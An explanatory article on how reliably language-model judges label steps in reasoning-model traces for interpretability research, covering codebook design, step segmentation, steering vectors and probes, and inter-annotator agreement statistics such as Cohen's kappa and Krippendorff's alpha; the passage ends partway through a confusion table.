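# How reliable are language-model judges at labeling reasoning steps for interpretability research

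## Why researchers have language models label reasoning steps

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made such models common. In the working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, the model uses ordinary text to restate the problem, try an approach, do calculations, reconsider results and sometimes start over. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its output, are interested in traces because anyone can read them and because everything the model writes later depends on them.

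Reasoning traces are also long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter relative of R1 ten hard math problems and kept one right and one wrong trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The model produces each token in a separate pass through the network, which takes in all the text so far. Traditional interpretability methods often explain a single pass, which Bogdan and colleagues consider too fine-grained for reasoning models. A full account of why the model wrote "7" at token 3,000 would not explain why it had dropped its first method forty sentences earlier.

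Researchers divide a reasoning trace into steps and label each step by its function. A step is whatever unit receives a label, most often a sentence. A label is the category assigned to a step, such as planning, computing or backtracking. The codebook, a term from content analysis in the social sciences, is the set of written definitions, examples and boundary rules for the labels. Several current codebooks draw on a much older account of the functional stages of problem solving, the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), which has four stages of understanding the problem, planning, carrying out the plan and looking back.

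The judge is the language model that assigns the labels. Researchers use one mainly because there are so many steps to label. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, needed labels for 78,955 segments from 330 traces. By contrast, when Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, wanted people to check a judge's work, seven annotators labeled a total of 84 spans. A keyword search would be even cheaper than a judge, but it ignores context. Wang and colleagues point out that an equation can be a new inference in one place and a recalled fact or an earlier result in another, so they give their judge the whole trace.

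### One pipeline from start to finish

Much of this research builds on *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., June 2025). Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues wanted to know whether a behavior such as backtracking corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. If it does, adding that direction while the model generates text should produce more backtracking, and subtracting it should produce less. A direction used this way is called a steering vector.

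The categories came from reading. The team looked through 100 traces by R1 and 100 answers by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a long reasoning trace, and settled on six behaviors:

- initializing: restating the task and giving first thoughts
- deduction: drawing a conclusion from the current approach
- adding knowledge: bringing in outside facts
- example testing: trying a case to check a hypothesis
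- uncertainty estimation: stating doubt or confidence
- backtracking: giving up the current approach for another

They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten areas, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. They collected traces from small "distilled" models, which DeepSeek had trained to reproduce R1's reasoning.

The judge, GPT-4o, receives a complete trace and must return the same text with a tag around each part, splitting any sentence that contains more than one behavior and omitting any text at the end that fits no label. It therefore divides and labels the trace in a single call. The codebook has roughly one line per category, with no worked examples and no rules for borderline cases. The full definition of backtracking is "The model decides to change its approach."

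Venhoff and colleagues first used the labels to count how often each kind of sentence appeared, comparing five distilled reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 of the tasks. The reasoning models wrote about twice as much (27.6 sentences against 14.4), and a larger share of their sentences were labeled as backtracking, uncertainty or example testing. The ordinary models spent more of their text on adding knowledge. However, the team capped each response at 1,000 tokens. On the hard problems in *Thought Anchors*, one of the same distilled models ran to four times that length, so on difficult tasks these shares may reflect only the opening of what the model would have written.

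Next, the labels decide which activations count as examples of a behavior. For every span that GPT-4o tagged as backtracking, say, the team took the activations at the token just before the span and at the tokens of the span itself, up to ten tokens. The token before is there to catch the moment when the model turns to the new behavior. The steering vector for category *c* at layer ℓ is then a difference between two averages:

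$$\mathbf{u}_\ell^c = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p\in D_+}\bar{\mathbf{a}}_\ell^c(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p\in D_-}\bar{\mathbf{a}}_\ell(p)$$

Here $D_+$ is the set of traces with at least one span labeled *c*, and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_\ell^c(p)$ is the mean activation over those spans in trace *p*. $D_-$ is the full set of traces, and the term on the right is their overall average activation. For backtracking, the formula subtracts this overall average from the average activation around backtracking. Only the judge's labels identify where backtracking occurs, so a wrong label puts the wrong activations into the average.

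The labels also help to choose the layer. A model has dozens of layers, and each yields its own candidate vector. To pick one, the team estimated how far adding the candidate just before a labeled span would shift the model's prediction of the next token. They used a gradient-based shortcut called attribution patching, which avoids rerunning the model for every candidate. The estimate itself involves no judge, but the judge's tags fix the places where the team computed it. The largest effects lay in the middle layers, for instance layer 12 for all four steered behaviors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. (The team left initializing and deduction out of the steering experiments, since ordinary models do both about as often.)

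Finally, Venhoff and colleagues also used labels to measure each vector's effect. They applied each vector to 50 new tasks and measured the change in the share of tokens labeled with the corresponding behavior. Adding the vectors raised backtracking, uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting them lowered all three.

The same judge almost certainly both selected the training examples and scored the result. The paper names GPT-4o as the annotator for "our experiments" in general. The section on steering results doesn't name a scorer, but the steered responses in the appendix carry the same tags in the same format as the training traces. This leaves a gap in the evidence. Suppose GPT-4o tended to tag any sentence containing "Wait" as backtracking, whether or not the approach changed. The vector would then partly encode a tendency to write "Wait", steering would produce more of it, and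 the judge would count the extra "Waits" as backtracking. Testing on 50 unseen tasks protects against a vector that works only on the original tasks, but not against a quirk of the judge, because the judge labels the new tasks with the same prompt.

The printed example suggests that the effect is more than such an artifact, at least for adding knowledge. The task asks for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. A count of the tags in the appendix shows that the judge marked 5 of 21 spans in the original response as adding knowledge. With the vector added, it marked 8 of 13. The difference is also visible in the text, which now explains suits, combinations and the hypergeometric distribution at length. With the vector subtracted, the judge marked 2 of 8. That text has less explanation, but the share of spans is about the same as in the original because the whole response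 got shorter. One example is limited evidence, but it shows that the size of a steering effect depends on whether one counts spans, tokens or occurrences.

### Consistent and wrong

In the same card problem, the original response contains the line "Let me write that down:" and, later, "Let me calculate that:". GPT-4o tagged both as initializing. Neither fits the prompt's definition, because both come mid-solution and neither restates the task or gives first thoughts. But the judge tagged two similar lines the same way, and it might well do so on every rerun.

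Reliability is how far repeated or independent labeling gives the same result, and validity is how far a label captures what it is supposed to capture. A judge that tags every "Let me calculate that:" as initializing is perfectly reliable on those lines but has no validity there. Agreement statistics mostly measure reliability, so they can be high even when all the labelers make the same mistake.

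A sentence in a trace can be false and still be labeled correctly. In the version with the vector subtracted, the model refers to "the remaining 27 non-heart cards", but a deck has 39. GPT-4o labeled the sentence as adding knowledge, which is defensible because the sentence serves to supply a fact, even though the fact is wrong. Wang and colleagues explicitly state that labels describe the role of the text, whether or not its claims are correct. If a codebook omits this rule, the judge may apply one of its own.

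Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that GPT-4o "occasionally produced false positives and false negatives", and they suggest using several judges or human validation as a remedy. "Occasionally" could mean one step in fifty or one in five, and for a rare behavior like backtracking, that difference could change the finding.

### What researchers build on the labels

Claims about how common a behavior is depend most directly on the labels, because they are counts of labels. Besides the comparison of reasoning and ordinary models above, one example is *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, in which Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini sort traces into six states, then studied how often each state occurs and which states tend to follow which. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, their most accurate model averaged 226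 sentence-level states per trace and solved 83% of the problems, while the least accurate setup averaged about 30 and solved 43%. They merge neighboring steps that share a label, so a judge that labels similar steps inconsistently makes the sequence longer. They describe their framework as a model of the text and make no claim about the network's internal mechanisms.

Other claims concern how categories differ. To test these, a researcher measures something about each step without the judge and uses the labels only to group the steps. Bogdan and colleagues regenerated the rest of a trace 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it, then compared the final answers. They counted only replacements that differed in meaning from the original sentence. Sentences labeled as planning or as managing uncertainty (which includes backtracking) changed the answers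 more than sentences that recalled facts or computed. With a cruder measure, which cuts the trace off after each sentence and forces an answer, computing sentences ranked highest. The labels were the same both times, so the results differ because the two methods measure importance differently. But if GPT-4o had mislabeled many planning sentences as computing, both comparisons would have shifted, even with exact resampling.

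Differences between categories have practical uses too. In *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) labeled steps with 13 types and found that the number of verification or self-reflection steps is a good signal for when to stop a model that has probably found its answer. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, took more than a second per step, which was too slow to run alongside the model, so they trained small text classifiers to reproduce its labels. Using the classifiers' tags to decide when to stop reduced token use by 20 to 50% at roughly comparable accuracy.

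The most ambitious claims are about where a behavior is represented inside the model. The two tools for this are steering vectors and probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from the model's activations. Bogdan and colleagues trained one on the last layer of their 14-billion-parameter model and reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 over eight categories. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the categories.) The probe learned to predict GPT-4o's labels. A high score shows that the activations carry enough information to predict those labels, but a probe can also learn GPT-4o's regular mistakes.

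Wang and colleagues took this approach furthest. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, the experts. A probe on the router's scores at one layer predicted the judge's six labels for single tokens at a macro-F1 of 0.61, where always guessing the most common label gives 0.10. For whole segments, the router features reached 0.71 and a classifier that saw only the words reached 0.57, so the probe was detecting more than words like "Wait". They then used the labels to find experts associated with planning, reflection and restatement, and changed how often the router picked them. The number of output tokens fell by a median of 30%, and accuracy never dropped by more than half a point. Neither measure needs a behavior label, so a quirk in the judge could have led them to the wrong experts but could not have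 made the steering look successful. The design is better than that of Venhoff and colleagues in this respect, but shorter output does not show that the model planned or reflected less.

Several of these researchers qualify the "where" claims. Jeong and colleagues found that eight types of operation were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, but they describe their categories as a framework for functions expressed in the text, not an exhaustive account of the model's hidden computation. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, argue that vectors built from contrasting examples mostly detect behavior already in the text, and they found that such features are poor predictors of what a model will do next. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that selecting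 behaviors by their surface wording dilutes the steering signal. The group behind the 2025 pipeline has since changed its order of work. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) first used an algorithm to find clusters in the activations of whole sentences, then asked a language model to name them.

The original pipeline, published in 2025, used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as its judge, but several later studies use newer models. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) chose GPT-5 after testing several models against 7,067 sentences with human-verified labels. Jeong and colleagues also used GPT-5, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each apply the same codebook separately. An error rate measured on GPT-4o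 in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the labels in these studies are. GPT-4o is still in use, however. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (August 2026) used it to mark which behaviors appear in a response, with three other models as a cross-check.

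## Writing the categories and dividing the trace into steps

Any judge model can only apply the categories it receives. The one-line definition of backtracking in the 2025 steering-vector pipeline doesn't specify whether redoing a sum counts as a change of approach, or whether a model that considers a second method but stays with the first has backtracked. The judge still has to label these cases, and its labels may differ from the researcher's or be inconsistent from one trace to the next.

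Content analysts met the same problem with human coders, and their remedy is a fuller codebook. In a list of standard elements from Columbia University, each category has a name, a definition, rules for when it applies and when it doesn't, and an example. An entry for backtracking on that pattern, with a borderline case added, might look like this:

- Name: backtracking
- Definition: the step gives up the current approach and turns to another.
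- Use it when: the text drops a method, a case or an assumption and starts on a different one, with or without a word like "wait".
- Do not use it when: the text repeats a calculation by the same method, or expresses doubt and then carries on.
- Example: "The substitution isn't simplifying anything, so I'll set up coordinates instead."
- Borderline: "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7." The sentence checks one product and keeps the method, so it is not backtracking.

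First drafts of codebook entries need revision. The usual procedure is to draft the definitions, have two or more people label a small batch independently, discuss the disagreements, revise the rules, and repeat with a new batch until the rules no longer need changes. The researchers then freeze the codebook and test agreement on material they didn't use to write it. The labelers have to work independently because people who confer can agree for reasons that aren't in the codebook, and the next reader or the judge won't have those reasons. The test material has to be new because a rule written to settle a dispute about one sentence will work for that sentence but may not work for others.

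Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, followed this procedure more fully than most studies do. They studied what models do in their traces when writing or repairing Python code, and people did all the labeling, without a model judge. They developed the codebook in four rounds of 12 traces each, 2,290 segments in all. Every round mixed short, medium and long traces, half with correct solutions and half with incorrect ones. Three of the researchers labeled the first round with no fixed categories, and two of them applied and refined the emerging codebook in the other three rounds. To prevent bias, the labelers did not see which solutions were correct. After the fourth round they found no recurring pattern that called for a new category or a changed rule, so they froze the codebook at six categories.

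Three of them then labeled 92 segments from eight new traces. All three agreed on 70 of the 92, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.790. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what the labelers' category frequencies would produce by chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Cohen's kappa is used for two labelers and Fleiss' kappa for more.) They settled the disagreements and refined the boundary rules again, and two of them then labeled 3,943 segments from another 104 traces. Those two agreed on 68.6% of the segments, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.57.

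The second measurement, 0.57, is a better guide to the codebook than the first, 0.790, because it rests on more than forty times as many segments. The eight test traces also seem to have been short, averaging 11.5 segments against 38 in the main sample and 48 during development, and short traces may contain fewer passages that are hard to label. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to boundary cases, which remain common when a codebook is applied to new data.

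*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives three more pieces of advice for working with a judge. The codebook should be the main part of the prompt. Researchers should decide before they start how much agreement with human labels their analysis needs, because otherwise they will keep adjusting the prompt until the agreement looks acceptable. The prompt's examples must not come from the human-labeled set used to measure the judge. If someone tries twenty wordings on the same 200 sentences and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. The guide also warns against expecting a judge to match people almost perfectly where people only moderately agree with each other, as with the agreement of 0.57 above.

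### Giving the judge a guidebook

*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how much a full codebook helps a judge. The study used 38 of R1's responses to math questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, with two responses for each of 19 skills. People labeled each of the 3,087 sentences with one of seven categories (read, analyze, plan, implement, explore, verify and monitor) and each of the 915 paragraphs with one of three (general, explore and verify). Two researchers on the team first each piloted a draft guidebook on five responses and revised it, and three trained annotators then labeled the rest.

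For each category, the guidebook gives a definition, guidelines, typical phrases, features that distinguish it from neighboring categories, and an example. The sentence version ends with a list of rulings on easily misunderstood cases. Li and colleagues had three judges do the task with some labeled examples, with the guidebook, with both, and with neither. The figures are the share of the judges' labels that matched the human labels.

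| Judge | Unit | Neither | Examples | Guidebook | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Sentence | 0.595 | 0.604 | 0.676 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4.1 | Paragraph | 0.444 | 0.559 | 0.740 | 0.757 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sentence | 0.590 | 0.628 | 0.655 | 0.626 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Paragraph | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.723 | 0.697 |
| GPT-4o | Sentence | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.577 | 0.609 |
| GPT-4o | Paragraph | 0.388 | 0.537 | 0.656 | 0.714 |

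The guidebook helped every judge, far more with paragraphs than with sentences. Examples alone raised GPT-4.1's sentence accuracy by less than one point. Adding examples to the guidebook made Gemini slightly worse.

The gain for paragraphs was probably so large because a judge can't guess the labeling rules, reasonable as they are, from the category names alone. Once the model starts a checking routine, every paragraph of that routine counts as verify, including paragraphs of plain algebra and the one with the final boxed answer. Paragraphs after the first attempt at a solution are normally explore or verify, and hardly ever general. The sentence categories are closer to the everyday meaning of their names, so the judge has less to learn. All three judges are old by now, and a 2026 model may well do better without help, but it would still need to be told the paragraph rules.

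The exact figures warrant caution. Li and colleagues scored the judges on all of their labeled data, which apparently includes the pilot responses that shaped the guidebook. They also report an accuracy of 0.805 for GPT-4.1 with the guidebook and examples on a 30% subset of the sentences. If the overall figure is 0.681, accuracy on the other 70% would be about 0.63, and they don't explain the gap. They also don't report how well the human annotators agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the judge.

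Some of it may come from contradictions in the guidebook. Its definition of *analyze* excludes concrete calculation, and a separate note tells annotators to put any sentence that substitutes values under *implement*. But the list of rulings at the end assigns "The slope m₁ is (0-1)/(32/7-4)" to *analyze*, on the grounds that finding a slope is analytic work. A judge that follows the definition will be marked wrong on that sentence. Contradictions like this are easy to introduce because rulings are added one dispute at a time, and the pilot rounds are the time to catch them.

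A judge can also help with revision. In *Probing the "Psyche" of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare its first labels with human ones and write tips for its own prompt. Their method then combined the better prompts and discarded the worse ones over several generations. Such tips could gradually redefine the categories to suit a small training set, so Chen, Yu and colleagues allowed only minor changes to the category descriptions and left one section of the prompt free for tips.

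### Where the categories come from

Li and colleagues took their categories from the theory of Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics educator who in 1985 divided students' problem solving into six kinds of episode, based on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud. A borrowed scheme like this has a rationale and allows comparison with human problem solvers, and the researcher can't easily have shaped it to produce a particular finding. But it may not fit a model's traces. Li and colleagues had to add a seventh category, monitor, for the many short interjections in R1's traces, such as "Wait" and "Hmm".

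Chen, Yu and colleagues drew on logic, education theory and cognitive psychology to define 17 categories. Some are hard to tell apart. "Branch changing" means shifting from the current path to an alternative, and "strategy regulation" means adjusting the overall strategy after reflection. A sentence that most codebooks would call backtracking could fit either.

Categories developed by reading traces fit the material better. In Huang and colleagues' bug-fixing traces, the largest category was diagnosis and localization (explaining a failure or pointing to the faulty code), with 46.1% of segments. It never occurred when the same models wrote new functions, and a scheme designed for math problems would not include it. But these categories depend on which traces the researchers read and what they noticed in them.

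*Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues against any scheme that researchers fix in advance, because it favors the researchers' own theories and misses behavior nobody thought to look for. In its alternative, LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), a language model proposes the categories by reading two reasoning models' traces on the same question and describing how they differ. It then marks those features in other traces, and a simple statistical classifier learns from the marks to predict which model wrote each trace. Whenever the classifier gets a trace wrong, the language model compares that trace with its counterpart again and proposes more features. The process stops after 20 rounds without a change.

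Across 12 open models, LOT identified which of two models produced a trace with 80 to 100% accuracy when the models differed substantially in size, family or specialty. On models of different sizes, it beat a fixed human-made taxonomy by 11.7% on average. It also found behaviors that a human list would probably lack, such as two text-only models sometimes "visualizing" a molecule by writing out its structural formula. But LOT looks for differences, so if two models verify their work equally often, verification doesn't help the classifier and may never become a category, however much of the text it takes up. Each pair of models also gets its own taxonomy, so the results for one pair don't transfer easily to another. LOT is therefore good for finding candidate categories that a researcher can then define properly, but less suited to describing a whole trace.

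Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, built the categories from the first three words of each sentence, without having a language model interpret the text. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models and counted an opening as a "pivot" if it appeared in at least 100 traces and three datasets and consisted of common words. This left 5,464 pivots, such as "let me check" and "so the answer". A small text encoder turned each pivot into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm grouped them into seven "operators": initiating, qualifying, grounding, inferring, hypothesizing, backtracking and constraining.

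The method labels a new trace by looking up the openings of its sentences, which takes under a millisecond and gives the same answer every time. Lee and colleagues did use a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose the number of clusters. They tried six to eleven and kept seven, which gave the highest agreement with the judge (a kappa of 0.693). Three judges later sorted 350 new spans into the right cluster 70 to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. But the judges could see the 12 most typical openings of each cluster, and the spans begin with openings from those clusters, so a judge could score well by matching phrases.

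A step's opening phrase may not reveal what the step does, as one of Lee and colleagues' own analyses suggests. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 of the backtracking events in context, on a set of graduate-level science questions. In 85.4% of them, the reasoning model was only rechecking a single calculation or claim. In 12.8% it reopened one case or subproblem, and in 1.6% it abandoned its strategy. The steering-vector pipeline defines backtracking as a change of approach, and only the last group clearly fits that definition. The counts in two studies of "backtracking" can therefore cover almost entirely different things, so a published study should include its codebook.

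### One sentence under five codebooks

Suppose a trace contains the line "Let me verify: 7 × 12 = 84." It includes both an announced check and a computation. The table applies five studies' written definitions to this line. None of the studies labeled it, and a real judge might label it differently.

| Study | What receives a label | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The sentence | Verify |
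| Huang and colleagues | The paragraph around it | Whatever the paragraph mainly does |
| Lee and colleagues | The span that starts with "Let me verify" | Initiating |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues | The paragraph, with every label that applies | Self-monitoring evaluation and deductive reasoning, perhaps others |
| The steering-vector pipeline | Whatever spans the judge marks | Deduction for the sum; no category for checking |

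Li and colleagues' guidebook nearly covers this case. Its model example of verify is a sentence that announces a double-check and then does the arithmetic. But it puts "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" under analyze, as a small check within ongoing work. The two are hard to tell apart, and GPT-4.1's most common errors on their test subset were labeling analyze and implement sentences as verify.

When a step has two functions, a codebook can require a label for the main one, allow both labels, or divide the step. Huang and colleagues allowed one label per segment because this made agreement easy to calculate and category frequencies easy to compare. A codebook that allows only one label needs a rule for choosing it, for example that a step which announces a check and then does a computation is labeled as a check, because otherwise each labeler will make up their own rule.

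Allowing several labels per step loses less information but complicates the later analysis. The category shares no longer sum to 100%. If a researcher builds steering vectors from the labels, the activations from a step labeled both checking and computing enter both averages, which makes the two vectors more alike. Agreement is also harder to score. Chen, Yu and colleagues counted a match only when the judge gave a step exactly the same set of labels as the human experts, and their best prompts reached close to 60%. That would be poor for a choice among seven labels, but it is harder to interpret for exact sets drawn from 17, because a judge that finds two of three correct labels scores the same as one that finds none. Less strict statistics exist, and the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for labels with several values at once.

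Li and colleagues avoid part of the problem by labeling both sentences and paragraphs. When a model plans how it will check its answer, they label the sentence "plan" and the paragraph "verify", so nobody has to choose between the two. This works when the second function belongs to the wider passage, but it doesn't separate the announcement from the calculation in "Let me verify: 7 × 12 = 84", since both are in the same sentence.

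### Where one step ends

Dividing that sentence at the colon would give each part its own label, but a codebook with that rule would also divide the text in many places where the function doesn't change. Every choice of unit has drawbacks. Paragraphs, which average 3.4 sentences in Li and colleagues' data, are long enough to show what a passage is for, but they mix functions. Sentences mix fewer functions but depend more on the surrounding text for their meaning. Clauses mix the fewest, but a labeler who sees only "7 × 12 = 84" can't tell that it is part of a check.

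Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns that analysts who cut radio talk shows into 30-second intervals get units that are easy to count but separate questions from their answers.

Most studies divide traces into steps by a fixed rule. Li and colleagues used sentences and paragraphs. Chen, Yu and colleagues split at blank lines, as did Huang and colleagues, who also split segments of more than about 220 tokens at words like "Now", "Wait" and "Then". A rule gives the same steps every time and takes almost no compute, but the steps depend on punctuation and layout. In Li and colleagues' scheme, "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" is one step, labeled analyze. If the model had written "Wait." and then "7/4 times 4 is 7", there would be two steps, the first labeled monitor. A model that uses more full stops will therefore appear to monitor itself more than one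 that uses more commas. Anyone comparing two models' step counts should check for this and also report the share of tokens in each category, which depends less on where the trace is divided.

When the judge divides the trace into steps, as GPT-4o did in the steering-vector pipeline, the boundaries can follow the meaning of the text, but they can also change from run to run. The judge has to copy the whole trace while inserting tags, so it may drop or alter some text. A program should therefore compare the copy with the original before anyone uses the tags to locate activations.

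Some questions can be answered without dividing the trace into steps. In one version of LOT, the judge records only whether a feature occurs anywhere in a trace. In the other, it labels every sentence, which also captures how often the feature occurs. Labeling every sentence was 3 to 14% more accurate at telling apart the smallest and largest models of one family. Recording only presence loses the frequency information but avoids errors in where steps begin and end.

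A related choice is how much of the trace the judge sees when it labels a step. The judge needs some context because, as Chen, Yu and colleagues note, a label like "information organization", which covers restating earlier results, depends on what the earlier steps contained. Giving the judge the whole trace provides this context but also reveals later steps. Li and colleagues define explore partly as trying calculations that the model "might" abandon later. A judge that sees an attempt fail two paragraphs later may label it explore, but would have labeled the same sentence implement if the attempt had succeeded. This hindsight may do little harm when the researcher is counting behaviors. It matters more for a probe, since the researcher then trains it to read from the activations at one step something that only later text decided. In that case, the judge should see the trace only up to the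 step it is labeling.

### Measuring agreement on boundaries

Li, Huang and Chen, Yu and their colleagues all measured agreement on steps that were the same for every labeler. Their figures measure how often two labelers give the same label to the same piece of text, but not whether they would have divided the text in the same way. This matters little if a fixed rule divides the trace, because the rule will make the same cuts again. But if the judge divides it, a person who reviews the labels span by span has already accepted the judge's boundaries.

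Step boundaries can matter as much as the labels. The steering-vector pipeline uses only about ten tokens from the start of each span, so moving that start by eight tokens changes most of the data, even though the label stays the same and label agreement stays perfect. Testing for this requires two labelers, or two runs of the judge, to each divide the uncut trace into steps.

The simplest measure is an overlap score, which is the length of text that two spans share divided by the length they cover together. For example, "Let me verify: 7 × 12 = 84" is eight units long if each word, number and sign counts as one unit. One labeler marks all eight units as checking, and another marks the first three as checking and the last five as computing. Both found one check, so they agree perfectly if we compare only the number of checks. But their checking spans share three of the eight units, so the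 overlap score is 0.375.

Overlap scores have no correction for chance. Two labelers who mark long stretches of a trace will overlap a good deal wherever they put their boundaries. Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing, his word for dividing a text into units, makes that correction. For two overlapping spans *A* and *B*, it first calculates a difference:

$$\delta(A,B) = L(A\cup B) - L(A\cap B) + d\,L(A\cap B)$$

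*L* is length, and *d* is 0 if the two spans have the same label and 1 if they don't. The difference is the length of the text that only one span covers, plus the length of the shared text if the labels differ. In the example, the two checking spans differ by 5. The first labeler's checking span and the second's computing span differ by 3 + 5 = 8. The average over both overlaps is 6.5. A span that overlaps with nothing counts for twice its length.

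The average observed difference, $D_o$, is then set against $D_e$, the average that would result if the same spans met at random, regardless of their position and of who marked them:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means identical spans with identical labels, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Krippendorff's example, two people mark nine spans on a text 76 units long. The observed difference is 7.8 and the difference expected by chance is 15.24, so alpha is 0.488, which he calls unacceptable by any standard. Ignoring the labels raises alpha only to 0.515, so most of the disagreement is about where the spans are. A researcher with that result would gain little from rewriting the category definitions and more from improving the rules for where a step begins and ends.

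Krippendorff also gives related coefficients. One compares the entire text, including the parts that nobody marked. Another measures only whether the labelers marked the same text, and a third compares their labels where they did. On the same nine spans, with unordered categories, the four coefficients range from 0.337 to 0.488, so researchers have to state which one they report. *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016) documents free software for calculating them.

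Which coefficient to use depends on what the study counts. The whole-text version adds up lengths, so it suits a claim about the share of a trace that goes to checking. It is barely affected by whether a labeler marks one long check or three short ones in a row. That distinction changes the count if the claim is that a model backtracks nine times per problem, so the first version of alpha, which keeps each span intact, is the better choice there. For a steering vector built from a single behavior, both labelers can mark only that behavior. Alpha then directly measures how far they agree on the text that goes into the average.

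## Measuring agreement between judge and human coders

If a fixed rule divides the trace into steps, the judge and the human coders label the same steps, so only their labels can differ. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of steps to which both give the same label. It can look acceptable even when the labels have almost nothing to do with the steps. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two people, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Meg uses 1 twice and Owen uses it four times. If each had assigned the same number of 1s at random, they would have agreed on 5.6 items on average.

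Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that chance level. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960):

$$p_o = \frac{\text{steps with matching labels}}{\text{all steps}}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k q_k, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of steps that the two labelers put in category *k*. If both labeled at random in those proportions, they would both choose *k* on a share $p_k q_k$ of the steps. Summing over all categories gives $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance, $p_o - p_e$, divided by the maximum possible, $1 - p_e$. For Meg and Owen it is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.09.

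Later coefficients have the same general form but calculate chance differently or allow for more labelers.

| Statistic | Chance level | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | Next to any of the others |
| Cohen's kappa | From each labeler's own category shares | One judge against one set of human labels |
| Fleiss' kappa | From the shares of all labelers pooled | The same number of labels, three or more, on every step |
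| Krippendorff's alpha | From pooled shares, adjusted for small samples | Any number of labelers, with gaps in the data |
| Gwet's AC1 | From pooled shares, but low when one category dominates | Very uneven categories, though its use there is disputed |

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people label 12 items but leave out seven of the 48 possible labels. Alpha uses every item with at least two labels and comes to 0.743. When categories have an order, alpha can also count near misses as smaller disagreements, but planning, computing and checking have no order. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the standard measure because researchers were confused by the number of competing coefficients.

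### GPT-4.1's kappa by hand

When one judge is compared with one set of human labels, the choice of agreement coefficient often makes little difference. Li and colleagues published enough data on GPT-4.1, prompted with their guidebook and examples, to check this. The table compares the model's labels with the human labels on their test subset, which is 30% of the labeled sentences. Each cell is a percentage of all sentences, and the totals are sums of the published cells, which add up to 99.8 because of rounding.

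| Judge's label | People: Read | Analyze | Plan | Implement | Explore | Verify | Monitor | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 11.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| Analyze | 0.1 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
| Plan | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Implement | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Explore | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9.6 |
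| Verify | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 18.5 | 0.5 | 28.4 |
| Monitor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
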